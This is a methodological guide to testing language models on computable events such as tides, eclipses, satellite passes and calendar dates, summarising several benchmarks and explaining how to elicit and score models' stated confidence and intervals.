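A model may get a tide time wrong from memory but right when it can run a program or open a tide table. A score therefore means little unless the tester states what the model could use. Four conditions cover the main possibilities.

| Condition | What the model may do | What a right answer mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, short answer | Reply at once, without written working | Recalled answers and quick estimates |
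| Closed-book, long reasoning | Write out as much working as it needs | Recalled constants, a sound method and careful arithmetic |
| Code allowed | Write and run programs, without an internet connection | Choosing the right method, data and time scale |
| Search allowed | Look up web pages, but not run code | Finding the right table and reading it correctly |

The tester should put the same questions to the same model in all four conditions, starting a new conversation each time. The differences between the scores help show where the model has difficulty. Suppose a model gets 30% of new-moon times right with short answers, 75% with long reasoning and 98% with code. Writing out the reasoning adds 45 percentage points, and most of the remaining errors disappear when a program supplies the constants and does the arithmetic. Even a short answer may involve some unwritten calculation as well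 as recall, so matched pairs of questions are still useful in the first condition.

The code condition needs a computer without internet access, because otherwise a program could download NOAA's prediction. The tester therefore has to install an ephemeris beforehand and give the model the port's tidal constants or the satellite's element set. Two equally good programs could give slightly different times for the same moonrise if they use different libraries, so the tester should record which library each model used. For example, the remaining differences between the *Solarsystem* package and the DE440 ephemeris come mainly from the package's simplified orbital formulas.

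Satellite questions built on old element sets are unsuitable when the model can search, because it could look up the later set used to make the answer key.

### Settings to fix and record

The answers to many questions depend on the current date. On 5 December 2026, the next total solar eclipse is on 2 August 2027. A model that works from the wrong date, such as early 2026, will answer 12 August 2026 even if its astronomy is correct. Chat products often include the date in hidden instructions, but a direct connection to the same model may not. The question should therefore state the date, time and time zone. In the code condition, the tester should also set the computer's clock to UTC.

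A fixed answer format, such as "2027-08-31 17:41 UTC", lets a program score the answers. For *SPAN*, the test of calendar conversion, Miao and colleagues let models answer in free text and used GPT-4o to grade them. Its grades matched those of human graders on 1,232 of 1,260 answers, or 98%. This accuracy is good enough for comparing weak models but could distort a calibration test. If a grader rejects 2% of right answers, a model that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence will appear to be right only about 97% of the time.

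A model can also give different answers to the same question, so the tester should ask each question several times. The Decoder describes a test of unpublished physics problems on which performance fell sharply when models had to be right four times out of five. Some drop is expected, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet that standard only 19% of the time.

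Repeated answers are less informative than answers to new questions. If a tester asks each question *m* times, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question, the effective number of answers is:

effective number = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a model answers 200 questions five times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.6, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 294 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would lower the calculated standard error to 1.4 points and make small differences between models look more certain than they are.

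The tester should record the exact model version and how much reasoning the model was allowed. For example, *Automated, auditable dating of the Babylonian Astronomical Diaries with language models and astronomical tools* (Pinheiro, Ting and colleagues, 2026) reports using gpt-6-luna-2026-09-22 at low reasoning effort. If a length limit cuts off an answer, the tester should count it separately from answers that give a wrong time.

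Hidden tools and clues can spoil a closed-book test. A chat product may search the web or run code without making this obvious, so it is safer to use the developer interface with every tool switched off and to keep the full log. Labels can also contain clues. The catalogue numbers of the Babylonian tablets encode their published dates, so the researchers replaced them with arbitrary labels before the model saw the text. They also hid year numbers and kings' names. A file named after the date and time of an eclipse could also give away the answer.

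### Calendar conversion with and without tools

*SPAN*, from November 2025, is the closest evidence, because no benchmark directly covers eclipses, tides or satellite passes. It includes versions of all four conditions.

It covers the Gregorian, Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (Indian national) calendars. Answering each question requires converting a date between the Gregorian calendar and one of the others. Miao and colleagues generated 1,780 questions for each of 21 dates (1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060), or 37,380 in total. Some questions were about the date up to ten days or ten weeks away, and others were about the date of a festival up to five years away.

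The six models tested without tools dated from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did best, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 generally did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last, with less than 30% at every date. No model exceeded 80% at any date.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six models, no tools, fairly short working | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o with Bing search | 43.69% |
| OpenAI's o1, long reasoning | 59.29% |
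| GPT-4o writing code | 95.31% |

Only the two GPT-4o rows show the same model with different tools. Longer reasoning may explain o1's advantage, but o1 also differs from the other models in its training.

Code improved GPT-4o's results, but the model did not have to write a calendar converter because Miao and colleagues gave it theirs. It only had to turn the question into a few lines that called the converter and added or subtracted days. The same converter had produced the answer key, so answers that reproduced its errors would have been marked correct. Giving the model the tester's own eclipse program would be the equivalent in an eclipse test. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write such a program should withhold it and compute the answer key with different software.

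The yes/no questions have another flaw. Each asked whether a given date was correct, and the answer was always "Yes". These questions made up half of the test, so a program that answered "Yes" to everything would have scored at least 50%, well above the models' average.

The models did not exploit this. They averaged 18.86 points more on yes/no questions than on questions that asked for a date, which implies scores of about 44% and 25%. A score below 50% on yes/no questions suggests that the models often worked out a wrong date and answered "No" because it differed from the one in the question. An eclipse test should offer a false date in half of its yes/no questions.

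### Why accuracy fell for future dates

All six models did much worse on future dates than on past ones. This happened with both plain dates and festivals, in both question formats and in both directions of conversion. Miao and colleagues did not test why, but their other results help narrow down the possible causes.

Future dates are probably no harder to convert than past ones, since the rules of these calendars don't become more complicated after 2025 and GPT-4o with code stayed accurate throughout the century. Its success also shows that the future questions were worded clearly enough. It can't rule out errors in the converter's own future dates, because the agent and the answer key would share them.

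Another possibility is that errors build up as a model counts away from a date it remembers. The Islamic year is about 10.9 days shorter than the solar year, so a model that remembers one Islamic new year and moves it 11 days earlier for each later year will be about four days off after 35 years. But if the models had only counted from the present, they should have done worst for 1960, which is further from 2025 than 2060 is.

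Sparser training text about future dates would explain the difference between past and future. People have written about past festivals, anniversaries and events in more than one calendar, which gives a model many dates to copy or count from, but far fewer texts mention a Hebrew or Persian date in 2055. Two other results fit this explanation. Four of the six models did better on festivals than on plain dates, by between 2.87 and 12.60 points, and all six did better when they started from a Gregorian date, the kind that most web pages use. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training text. A festival question, for example, also requires different steps from a question about a date ten weeks away.

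Bing search improved GPT-4o's accuracy on future dates by an average of only 0.68 points. This result is harder to interpret, because there may have been little useful text to find, or GPT-4o may have searched badly.

The best explanation so far is therefore that sparser text leaves the models with too few remembered dates to count from, but nobody has tested this directly. A tester could do so by including the calendar's rules and one nearby matching pair of dates in each question. The fall would disappear if the models had lacked dates to count from, and remain if it had another cause.

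Eclipse questions might not show the same drop in accuracy, because some future eclipses have been written about far more than many past ones. Montana, for example, already has news stories about the 2044 eclipse. If a lack of text causes the drop, accuracy should depend more on how much has been written about an eclipse than on its date.

### Everyday calculations

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five models in October 2025 on 500 practical calculations, such as loan repayments, unit conversions and simple physics. Most of the team worked for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers.

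| Model (October 2025) | All questions | Maths and conversions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 26.6% |

The team sorted the wrong answers by cause. Rounding or precision errors accounted for 34.7% and other calculation errors for 33.4%. Wrong formulas caused 13.4%, wrong assumptions 11.8% and misused inputs 4.7%. Refusals, incomplete answers and invented facts were rare.

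The share of rounding errors reflects the strict scoring as well as the models' arithmetic, because an answer had to match every digit the calculator displayed. For a deposit of $50,000 at 5% interest, DeepSeek's answer was $1.82 below the correct balance of $53,892.27 and counted as wrong. If every rounding error had counted as correct, the average score would have risen from about 54% to 70%. If a question about a tide time had a half-hour tolerance, nearly all answers with errors this small would pass, but answers that used the wrong formula or starting value would still fail.

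Some questions also lacked a single true answer. One asked for the adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kilograms at six weeks, without naming the breed. The calculator used a rule of thumb (current weight divided by age in weeks, times 52), so a model that used a different rule was counted as wrong. Questions about computable events avoid this problem if they specify which conventions to use.

Outside the scored test, the team also tried correcting some models after they made a mistake. In the paper's example, the tester tells the model that *x* is −1.629 in the equations 5x + 3y = 1 and 6x + 5y = 5. This correction is wrong, because *x* is −10/7, or about −1.429. Testers should check their own answers by substituting them into the problem before they correct a model.

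ORCA doesn't fit neatly into any of the four conditions because the testers used the companies' ordinary chat pages, which may offer tools and set the reasoning budget automatically. The number of attempts is also unclear. According to Omni Calculator's *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math*, the team scored the first answer, but the paper describes asking once more when a model gave too few decimal places.

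The models also tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 in their results. If two models give the same tide time, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent calculations. A tester should not grade one model against another's answer.

### The astronomy olympiad and orbital mechanics

In the same month, models scored much higher on a much harder test. Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, gave five models the theory and data-analysis papers from the 2022 to 2025 astronomy olympiads for school students. The 57 problems require long derivations, so they are harder than multiple-choice tests such as *AstroMLab 1* (2024), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 85.0%.

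| Model (October 2025) | Theory: geometry and timekeeping | Theory: physics and mathematics | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| o3 | 64.2% | 89.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 77.1% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.4% | 70.3% | 47.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have placed first or second among the 200 to 300 students in each year's theory exam. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5 did slightly better than usual on the 2025 exam, which took place in August, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It scored 86.8% on that year's theory paper, compared with a four-year average of 84.2%.

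GPT-5 scored 90.4% in olympiad physics, while ChatGPT-5 scored 34.4% on ORCA's everyday physics questions. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the two tests. ORCA used the free chat product and accepted only an exact final number. In the olympiad study, the model received a sheet of constants and formulas, and expert graders gave partial credit. They took off points for an early slip but not for the later errors it caused. The two tests may also have used different versions of the model and different reasoning budgets.

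An eclipse or tide test is like ORCA in this respect, because a good derivation that ends at the wrong time is still a wrong answer. The olympiad scores therefore probably overstate how often these models would have produced a correct eclipse time in October 2025. They are better evidence about the models' methods. The models were weakest at geometry on a sphere, the area that matters most for predicting what an observer will see. They broke its basic rules, which a program needs to find where the Sun or a satellite appears in the sky.

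All five also confused different kinds of year. The tropical year, from one spring equinox to the next, lasts 365.2422 days. The sidereal year, in which the Earth returns to the same position relative to the stars, lasts 365.2564 days, about 20 minutes longer. A model that predicted an equinox by adding sidereal years would be about 41 minutes late after two years and would fail a test with a half-hour tolerance.

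Scores on orbital mechanics are older and less informative. *APBench and benchmarking large language model performance in fundamental astrodynamics problems* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a set of questions for space engineers. *Taramandal-GPT* gives scores for three question sets, each containing the one before, with 25, 169 and 299 questions.

| Model | 25 questions | 169 questions | All 299 |
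|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 60% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Taramandal-GPT | 56% | 44.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 29.6% | 32.1% |

The paper appeared in 2026, but the Qwen and Llama models date from 2024. The order of the sets is a poor guide to their difficulty. The scores imply that Qwen2.5-Math got about 46% of the 144 middle questions right, but 58% of the last 130.

APBench's tolerance is too loose for satellite passes. It accepts numerical answers within roughly 10% of the truth, which allows an error of about nine minutes for a 93-minute orbit. Over the 15 orbits in a day, that error would grow to more than two hours, and the satellite could be anywhere on its track. A model could therefore pass every APBench question about orbital periods and still be unable to predict a pass one day ahead.

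All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger, so these scores are most useful for showing which kinds of mistakes to look for.

### When a program does the astronomy

One user, spookywriter, reported that a model computed eclipses when asked for the last and next total eclipses at Lion's Head, a peak above Cape Town. Earlier models had searched the web and failed to find the dates.

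In January 2026 the blogger paid $200 for GPT-5.2 Pro and this time asked how to build an app that finds total eclipses at any place. The model gave a technical explanation after 17 minutes. The blogger then asked for a prototype in Python, and the model wrote a script in another 20 minutes. The blogger ran the script with the coordinates of Lion's Head and got 1026 for the last total eclipse. The next one is in 2238. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then turned the script into a website in a few hours.

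This is a plausible example of code succeeding where search had failed, because printed lists give eclipses by date, while a program can check every eclipse path against one place. But the blogger changed the model, the price tier and the question at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The script also relied on the published five-millennium eclipse catalogue, and the blogger reports no independent check of the script's results. A full answer would include a warning that the Earth's uneven rotation makes the 2238 result uncertain for places near the edge of the path.

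A controlled version would give several models the same catalogue and ask each to write a program. The tester would then run the programs on, say, 100 random places and check the results against an independent eclipse calculator. This would catch a program that works for Cape Town but fails for places near the poles or the date line.

The Babylonian project is much better documented and uses a current model. Babylonian scribes recorded eclipses, planets and the Moon on clay tablets for nearly six centuries, but the dates are now missing from many tablets. A fixed program extracts the observations from the translated text, then GPT-6-Luna checks them and looks for any the program missed. Other software uses an ephemeris to compare the observations with the sky in each of 701 possible years.

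The researchers tested the system on tablets with known dates and kept those dates hidden until the results were final. For 115 of the 120 tablets with the most useful evidence, the published year ranked first, either alone or in a tie. A single year ranked first for 86 tablets, and it was correct for 84 of them.

GPT-6-Luna never chose a year, so these results measure the whole system. On ten tablets, 88% of the observations that GPT-6-Luna added agreed with the published year. A larger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, did only one percentage point better, at roughly 20 times the price. When a good tool does the astronomy, models of very different sizes can get nearly the same score, so the code condition is a poor way to compare their knowledge of the sky.

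The model proposed 8,123 further observations, of which 795 passed the automatic checks. Most of the others repeated known observations or described events the system could not use, and some cited words that were not in the text. A tester who lets a model use code should similarly check that the numbers the model enters into its program come from the question.

### Wrong tide times at Sully Island

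Searching seems the easiest way to answer a tide question, since official tables are free and the model only has to read one, but a wrong answer can be dangerous. The BBC reported in December 2025 that the coastguard had to rescue two swimmers at Sully Island after ChatGPT's wrong tide times left them stranded. In the same report, quoted in *Planning a festive swim?* (Pam, 2025), Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned people not to rely on AI when planning outdoor activities.

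Tangermann instead credits a restaurant owner, Gordon Hadfield, who saw the swimmers wading back and used a megaphone to tell them to turn round. According to both accounts, ChatGPT's tide times were to blame. The region's tidal range can reach about 15 metres. At that range, the water rises nearly 4 metres in the hour around mid-tide, so even an hour's error can be dangerous.

Tangermann also quotes Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who told the BBC in a story about misled tourists that AI "just knows words". That could explain why a model would invent a time, but a model that finds the right table only has to copy a number from it. Since the source of ChatGPT's answer is unknown, the swimmers' case is weak evidence about how models perform with search.

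When a model does use a table, the size of its error can point to the cause. For a port with two high tides a day, the common slips look like this:

| Mistake in reading the table | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Takes high tide for low tide | About 6 hours 12 minutes |
| Reads the previous day's row | About 50 minutes early |
| Gives Greenwich time as British summer time | Exactly 1 hour early |
| Uses another port's table | The usual time difference between the ports |

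The daily shift in tide times varies from about half an hour to more than an hour, so the second and third mistakes can look alike. To tell them apart, the tester needs the page the model opened and the row it used. Sometimes the model copies the page correctly but the page is wrong, as when NOAA's San Francisco page did not adjust for daylight saving.

The tester can ask each question twice, once letting the model search for the table and once giving it the correct page. This separates errors in finding the table from errors in reading it. A model that fails both times probably can't read the table reliably. If it fails only when it has to search, it probably chose the wrong page, port or year, or answered from memory.

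## Asking for confidence and scoring it

The tests of calendar conversion, everyday calculation and olympiad astronomy scored models' answers but not their confidence. A tester who can only send questions and read the replies has three ways to measure a model's confidence.

| Method | Example for one high tide | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "06:10, with an 80% chance of being within 30 minutes" | 1 |
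| Stated interval | "90% sure that it falls between 05:20 and 07:00" | 1 |
| Agreement | 8 of 10 separate answers fall within 30 minutes of 06:10 | 10 |

The first two methods record the confidence stated to the user, while the third measures only how consistent the model's answers are when the question is repeated.

### Wording the request

A prompt for a stated probability might read:

"What time does NOAA predict for the first high tide at Boston on 9 March 2028, in Greenwich Mean Time? Give your single best estimate, even if you are unsure. Then give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that NOAA's time is within 30 minutes of your estimate. End with one line in the form YYYY-MM-DD HH:MM, P%."

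The prompt has to state the tolerance, because "How confident are you?" doesn't specify how close an answer must be to count as right. The last line uses letters instead of sample numbers so that the model has no figure to copy.

For an interval, the tester can replace everything after the first sentence with:

"Give an earliest and a latest time, with dates, so that there is a 90% chance that NOAA's time is between them, a 5% chance that it is earlier and a 5% chance that it is later."

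Splitting the remaining 10% equally matches the usual score for intervals, which rewards exactly that split. The dates matter if the interval crosses midnight.

The tester should settle the wording of the confidence question in advance and use it for every model. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, showed Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash their own answers to 99 trivia questions and asked for their confidence in three equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Switching from the original wording to either of the other two changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

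In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) offered models ten verbal confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. These classes are too coarse for a model that can run code, because it might be right 99% of the time about new moons and 92% of the time about satellite passes, and both rates fall in the top class.

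### When the model does not answer

If the tester drops refusals, each model in effect selects the questions it is scored on. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, although every question had a correct answer among its options, and it got 69.1% of the others right. Across four models, the abstention rate ranged from 27% to 82%.

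The prompt above therefore asks for a best estimate. If a model still refuses, the tester can ask once more and then report any remaining refusals separately. Recording a refusal as 0% confidence would be a mistake, because the model gave no answer to which a confidence could apply.

The tester should also record why the model refused, because "Nobody can compute this" is a good reply about a satellite pass six months away but a bad one about an eclipse.

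Some replies contain an answer but no usable confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard competition math problems, and the scoring program could extract a stated confidence in only three cases. Those three confidences averaged 92%, although the model got almost none of the 50 problems right.

### Scoring stated probabilities

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculates:

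ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *acc_b* is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and *conf_b* is the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

The *Brier score* works on single answers. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *c* and the result *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

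Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten tide questions and gets six right. If it states 90% every time, its Brier score is:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

If it states 60% every time, the score is:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.24

The ECE falls from 0.30 to zero. No other single percentage would give these ten answers a Brier score below 0.24. Statisticians call a score *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true belief. For an answer that has a probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is:

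p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

With *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.9, this is 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. The 0.09 is the penalty for overconfidence.

The first part of the formula can mislead. A model that guesses tide times at random and states 8%, the chance of a lucky guess, has an expected score of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074. That is far better than 0.24, but only because the model gives low confidence to answers that are nearly always wrong. A Brier score therefore needs the accuracy printed beside it, and comparing two models' Brier scores makes sense only if their accuracies are similar.

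### One confidence level for every answer

ECE has a different weakness in that it ignores discrimination. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on 50 answers and gets 42 of them right. It states 40% on the other 50 and gets 18 right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
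| Model B | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.75 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Model A has the better ECE, but only Model B's confidences help a user decide which tide times to check.

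This happened with real models in a small 2026 test of bird taxonomy. Six models each answered 54 questions about how many species belong to various genera, families and orders. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its almost constant confidence happened to match its almost constant accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made smaller errors. Although the test was too small to separate the best models from one another, it shows the flaw in ranking by ECE alone.

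Varying the stated confidence does not guarantee good calibration either. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

### Where stated confidence goes wrong

Kumaran and colleagues measured the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model on their multiple-choice questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.27, and the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60.

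They then rescaled the confidence with *isotonic regression*. Using a separate set of 1,000 questions, they replaced each confidence class with the share of its answers that had been right, without giving a higher class a lower value than the one below it. The ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 according to the paper's text, though its table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC did not improve.

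After rescaling, the four models therefore resembled Model A. If a model calls nearly everything "almost certain" and is right 64% of the time, rescaling turns "almost certain" into 64%. A tester should report the ECE before any rescaling, because users see the original percentages. A correction fitted to tide questions may not work for eclipses.

Meyer and colleagues found much better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, respectively. The models were newer and the questions easier than those used by Kumaran and colleagues, who included a plausible near miss among the options and had the models answer without written reasoning.

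In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three small open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The models' stated confidence bunched on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%.

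One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good responses. The reward here was *z* − (*c* − *z*)², which is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. Training Qwen3-8B this way lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

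The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. If a model almost never states 30%, training can almost never reward it for doing so. They prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it.

They therefore added an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from examples with more varied confidence. Each response's target confidence was halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at that question and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model got a question right 60% of the time, a right answer had a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. Averaged over all attempts, the targets still came to 60%.

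With this extra stage, the ECE after reinforcement learning was 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on general questions. The AUROC rose by four points on mathematics and two on general questions. An average gap of 18 points between confidence and accuracy on subjects outside the training is still large, and eclipse and tide questions would be outside most such training.

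*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This was also true of reasoning models. A high percentage on a tide time may therefore mostly reflect the model's willingness to give a time.

A tester can look for bunching by plotting the stated confidences of right and wrong answers separately. Because the events are computable, the tester can also easily vary the difficulty, for example by asking about the first, fifth and ninth high tides after a given one. If accuracy falls by 40 points as the questions get harder and confidence falls by only 10, the model has the fault that Wang and colleagues describe.

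### Agreement between repeated answers

To measure agreement, the tester asks the same question *K* times in separate conversations:

agreement = (answers that match the most common answer) / K

Two calculated times rarely match to the minute, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as a match. One option is to find the answer with the most other answers within 30 minutes of it, then count that group. If that answer is 06:10 and seven of the ten answers fall within 30 minutes of it, the agreement is 70%.

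A model's repeated answers can agree and all be wrong. If it always adds an average Saros to the time of the 2026 eclipse, every answer will put the 2044 eclipse 13 minutes late. Meyer and colleagues asked for three more answers to each trivia question. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below that of stated confidence.

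Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals on a larger scale in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. They also tested a combined score, the simple average of the agreement and the stated confidence for the most common answer.

| Signal | Answers per question | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sciences |
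|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two answers worked better than using either signal alone across eight. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar average, but there were so few wrong answers that they could easily have missed a gain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared the two signals on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated more closely with being right (0.31 against 0.21), while stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

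The larger study is the better guide, so someone who wants to know which tide times to trust should ask the model twice and combine the signals. But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, so the study doesn't show that a combined score of 80% means an 80% chance of being right. A tester who wants to know whether a model's own percentages are calibrated should score those percentages separately.

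### Scoring intervals

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For intervals from *l* to *u* and true values *y*:

coverage = (number of intervals with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 90%. A model could achieve this without knowing anything by giving nine intervals a year wide and one that is a second wide. The *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

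interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside)

Lower is better. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so every minute outside the interval costs 20 minutes. Suppose high tide comes at 11:15. An interval of 10:00 to 11:00 scores:

60 + 20 × 15 = 360 minutes

An interval of 9:00 to 12:00 contains the actual time of high tide, so its score is just its width, 180 minutes. If high tide had come at 10:40, the narrow interval would have scored 60, which is better because lower scores are better. The two intervals score the same when high tide comes six minutes after the narrow one ends.

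The score also shows what ignorance is worth. The next high tide must come within about 745 minutes, so a model that knows nothing should leave out 5% of that period at each end and give an interval about 670 minutes wide. Its expected score is:

745 × (1 − α/2) = 708 minutes

A model that averages more than 708 would have scored better by reporting complete ignorance. Testers can also use 708 as a fair score for a refusal, whereas the Brier score provides no such value.

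*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) takes the logarithm of each value before scoring, because its answers range from fractions to more than 100,000. Clock times don't need this, and taking logarithms would make the score depend on how long after midnight the tide came. Good intervals for satellite passes grow from seconds to more than an hour as the lead time increases, so the tester should average the scores separately for each lead time. Otherwise the passes furthest in the future would dominate the average.

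### Intervals that are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made of estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals at several confidence levels, and their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

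Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely improved its coverage. Its intervals contained the correct answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The researchers' proposed explanation is a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but sees only part of it each time, as if through a tunnel that points somewhere different on each attempt. If the visible part holds a share *β* of the probability, then:

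coverage = β × (1 − α)

With *β* at 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three levels. These figures are close to GPT-4o mini's results, but the results would also fit a model that ignores the requested percentage and gives much the same interval every time. The answer format may have contributed, because the ends of each interval had to be whole powers of ten, so a model could not widen an interval slightly.

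Repeating the question would help distinguish these explanations. If the tunnel moves, the model's intervals for the same tide should move too. The tester could then ask for a 90% interval 100 times and take the fifth-lowest start and the fifth-highest end. According to the theory, this would restore the missing width. If the model gives the same interval every time, this method can't help.

Epstein and colleagues tested a different correction, called *conformal prediction*, which needs some questions with known answers:

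1. For each of these *n* questions, find how far the truth lies outside the model's interval, counting it as negative if the truth is inside.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance.

With 99 tide questions and 90% intervals, the tester takes the 90th-smallest distance and extends both ends of each interval by that amount. If that distance is 25 minutes, an interval of 10:00 to 11:00 becomes 9:35 to 11:25. On FermiEval, this correction brought coverage close to the target at every confidence level. It also reduced the average interval score by 25% for the 90% intervals and by 59% for the 99% intervals.

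The method guarantees the right coverage on average, however bad the original intervals are, as long as the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. A correction based on Boston tides may fail at another port, and one based on next-day satellite passes will fail for passes six months ahead. The method also adds the same margin to every interval, so it can't show which answers are less reliable. As with rescaled percentages, the uncorrected intervals show how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its errors.

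The models in FermiEval are old, but newer ones have the same fault. *CausalDS* (2026) had 12 models analyse data and give 95% intervals for the size of an effect. Every model's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and most fell far short. On one of the paper's two exams, the model with the best coverage did not have the best overall score. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on news questions, and the best model's 90% intervals contained the correct answer 79.1% of the time.

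### Errors around the tidal cycle

Tide times repeat, so subtracting one time from another can exaggerate an error. Suppose the answer key has high tides at 06:10 and 18:35, the question is about the first, and the model answers 18:20. Subtracting the times gives an error of 12 hours 10 minutes, but the answer is only 15 minutes before the nearest high tide. The model has the state of the tide nearly right but has picked the wrong high tide.

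The answer is still wrong, but the tester learns more by recording both how far it is from the nearest high tide and whether that tide was the one in the question. Using the actual tides in the key is better than assuming a gap of exactly 745 minutes, because real gaps vary.

A guessed time can never be much more than 6 hours 12 minutes from the nearest high tide, and random guesses are off by about 3 hours 6 minutes on average. A model with an average error of three hours is therefore doing no better than chance.

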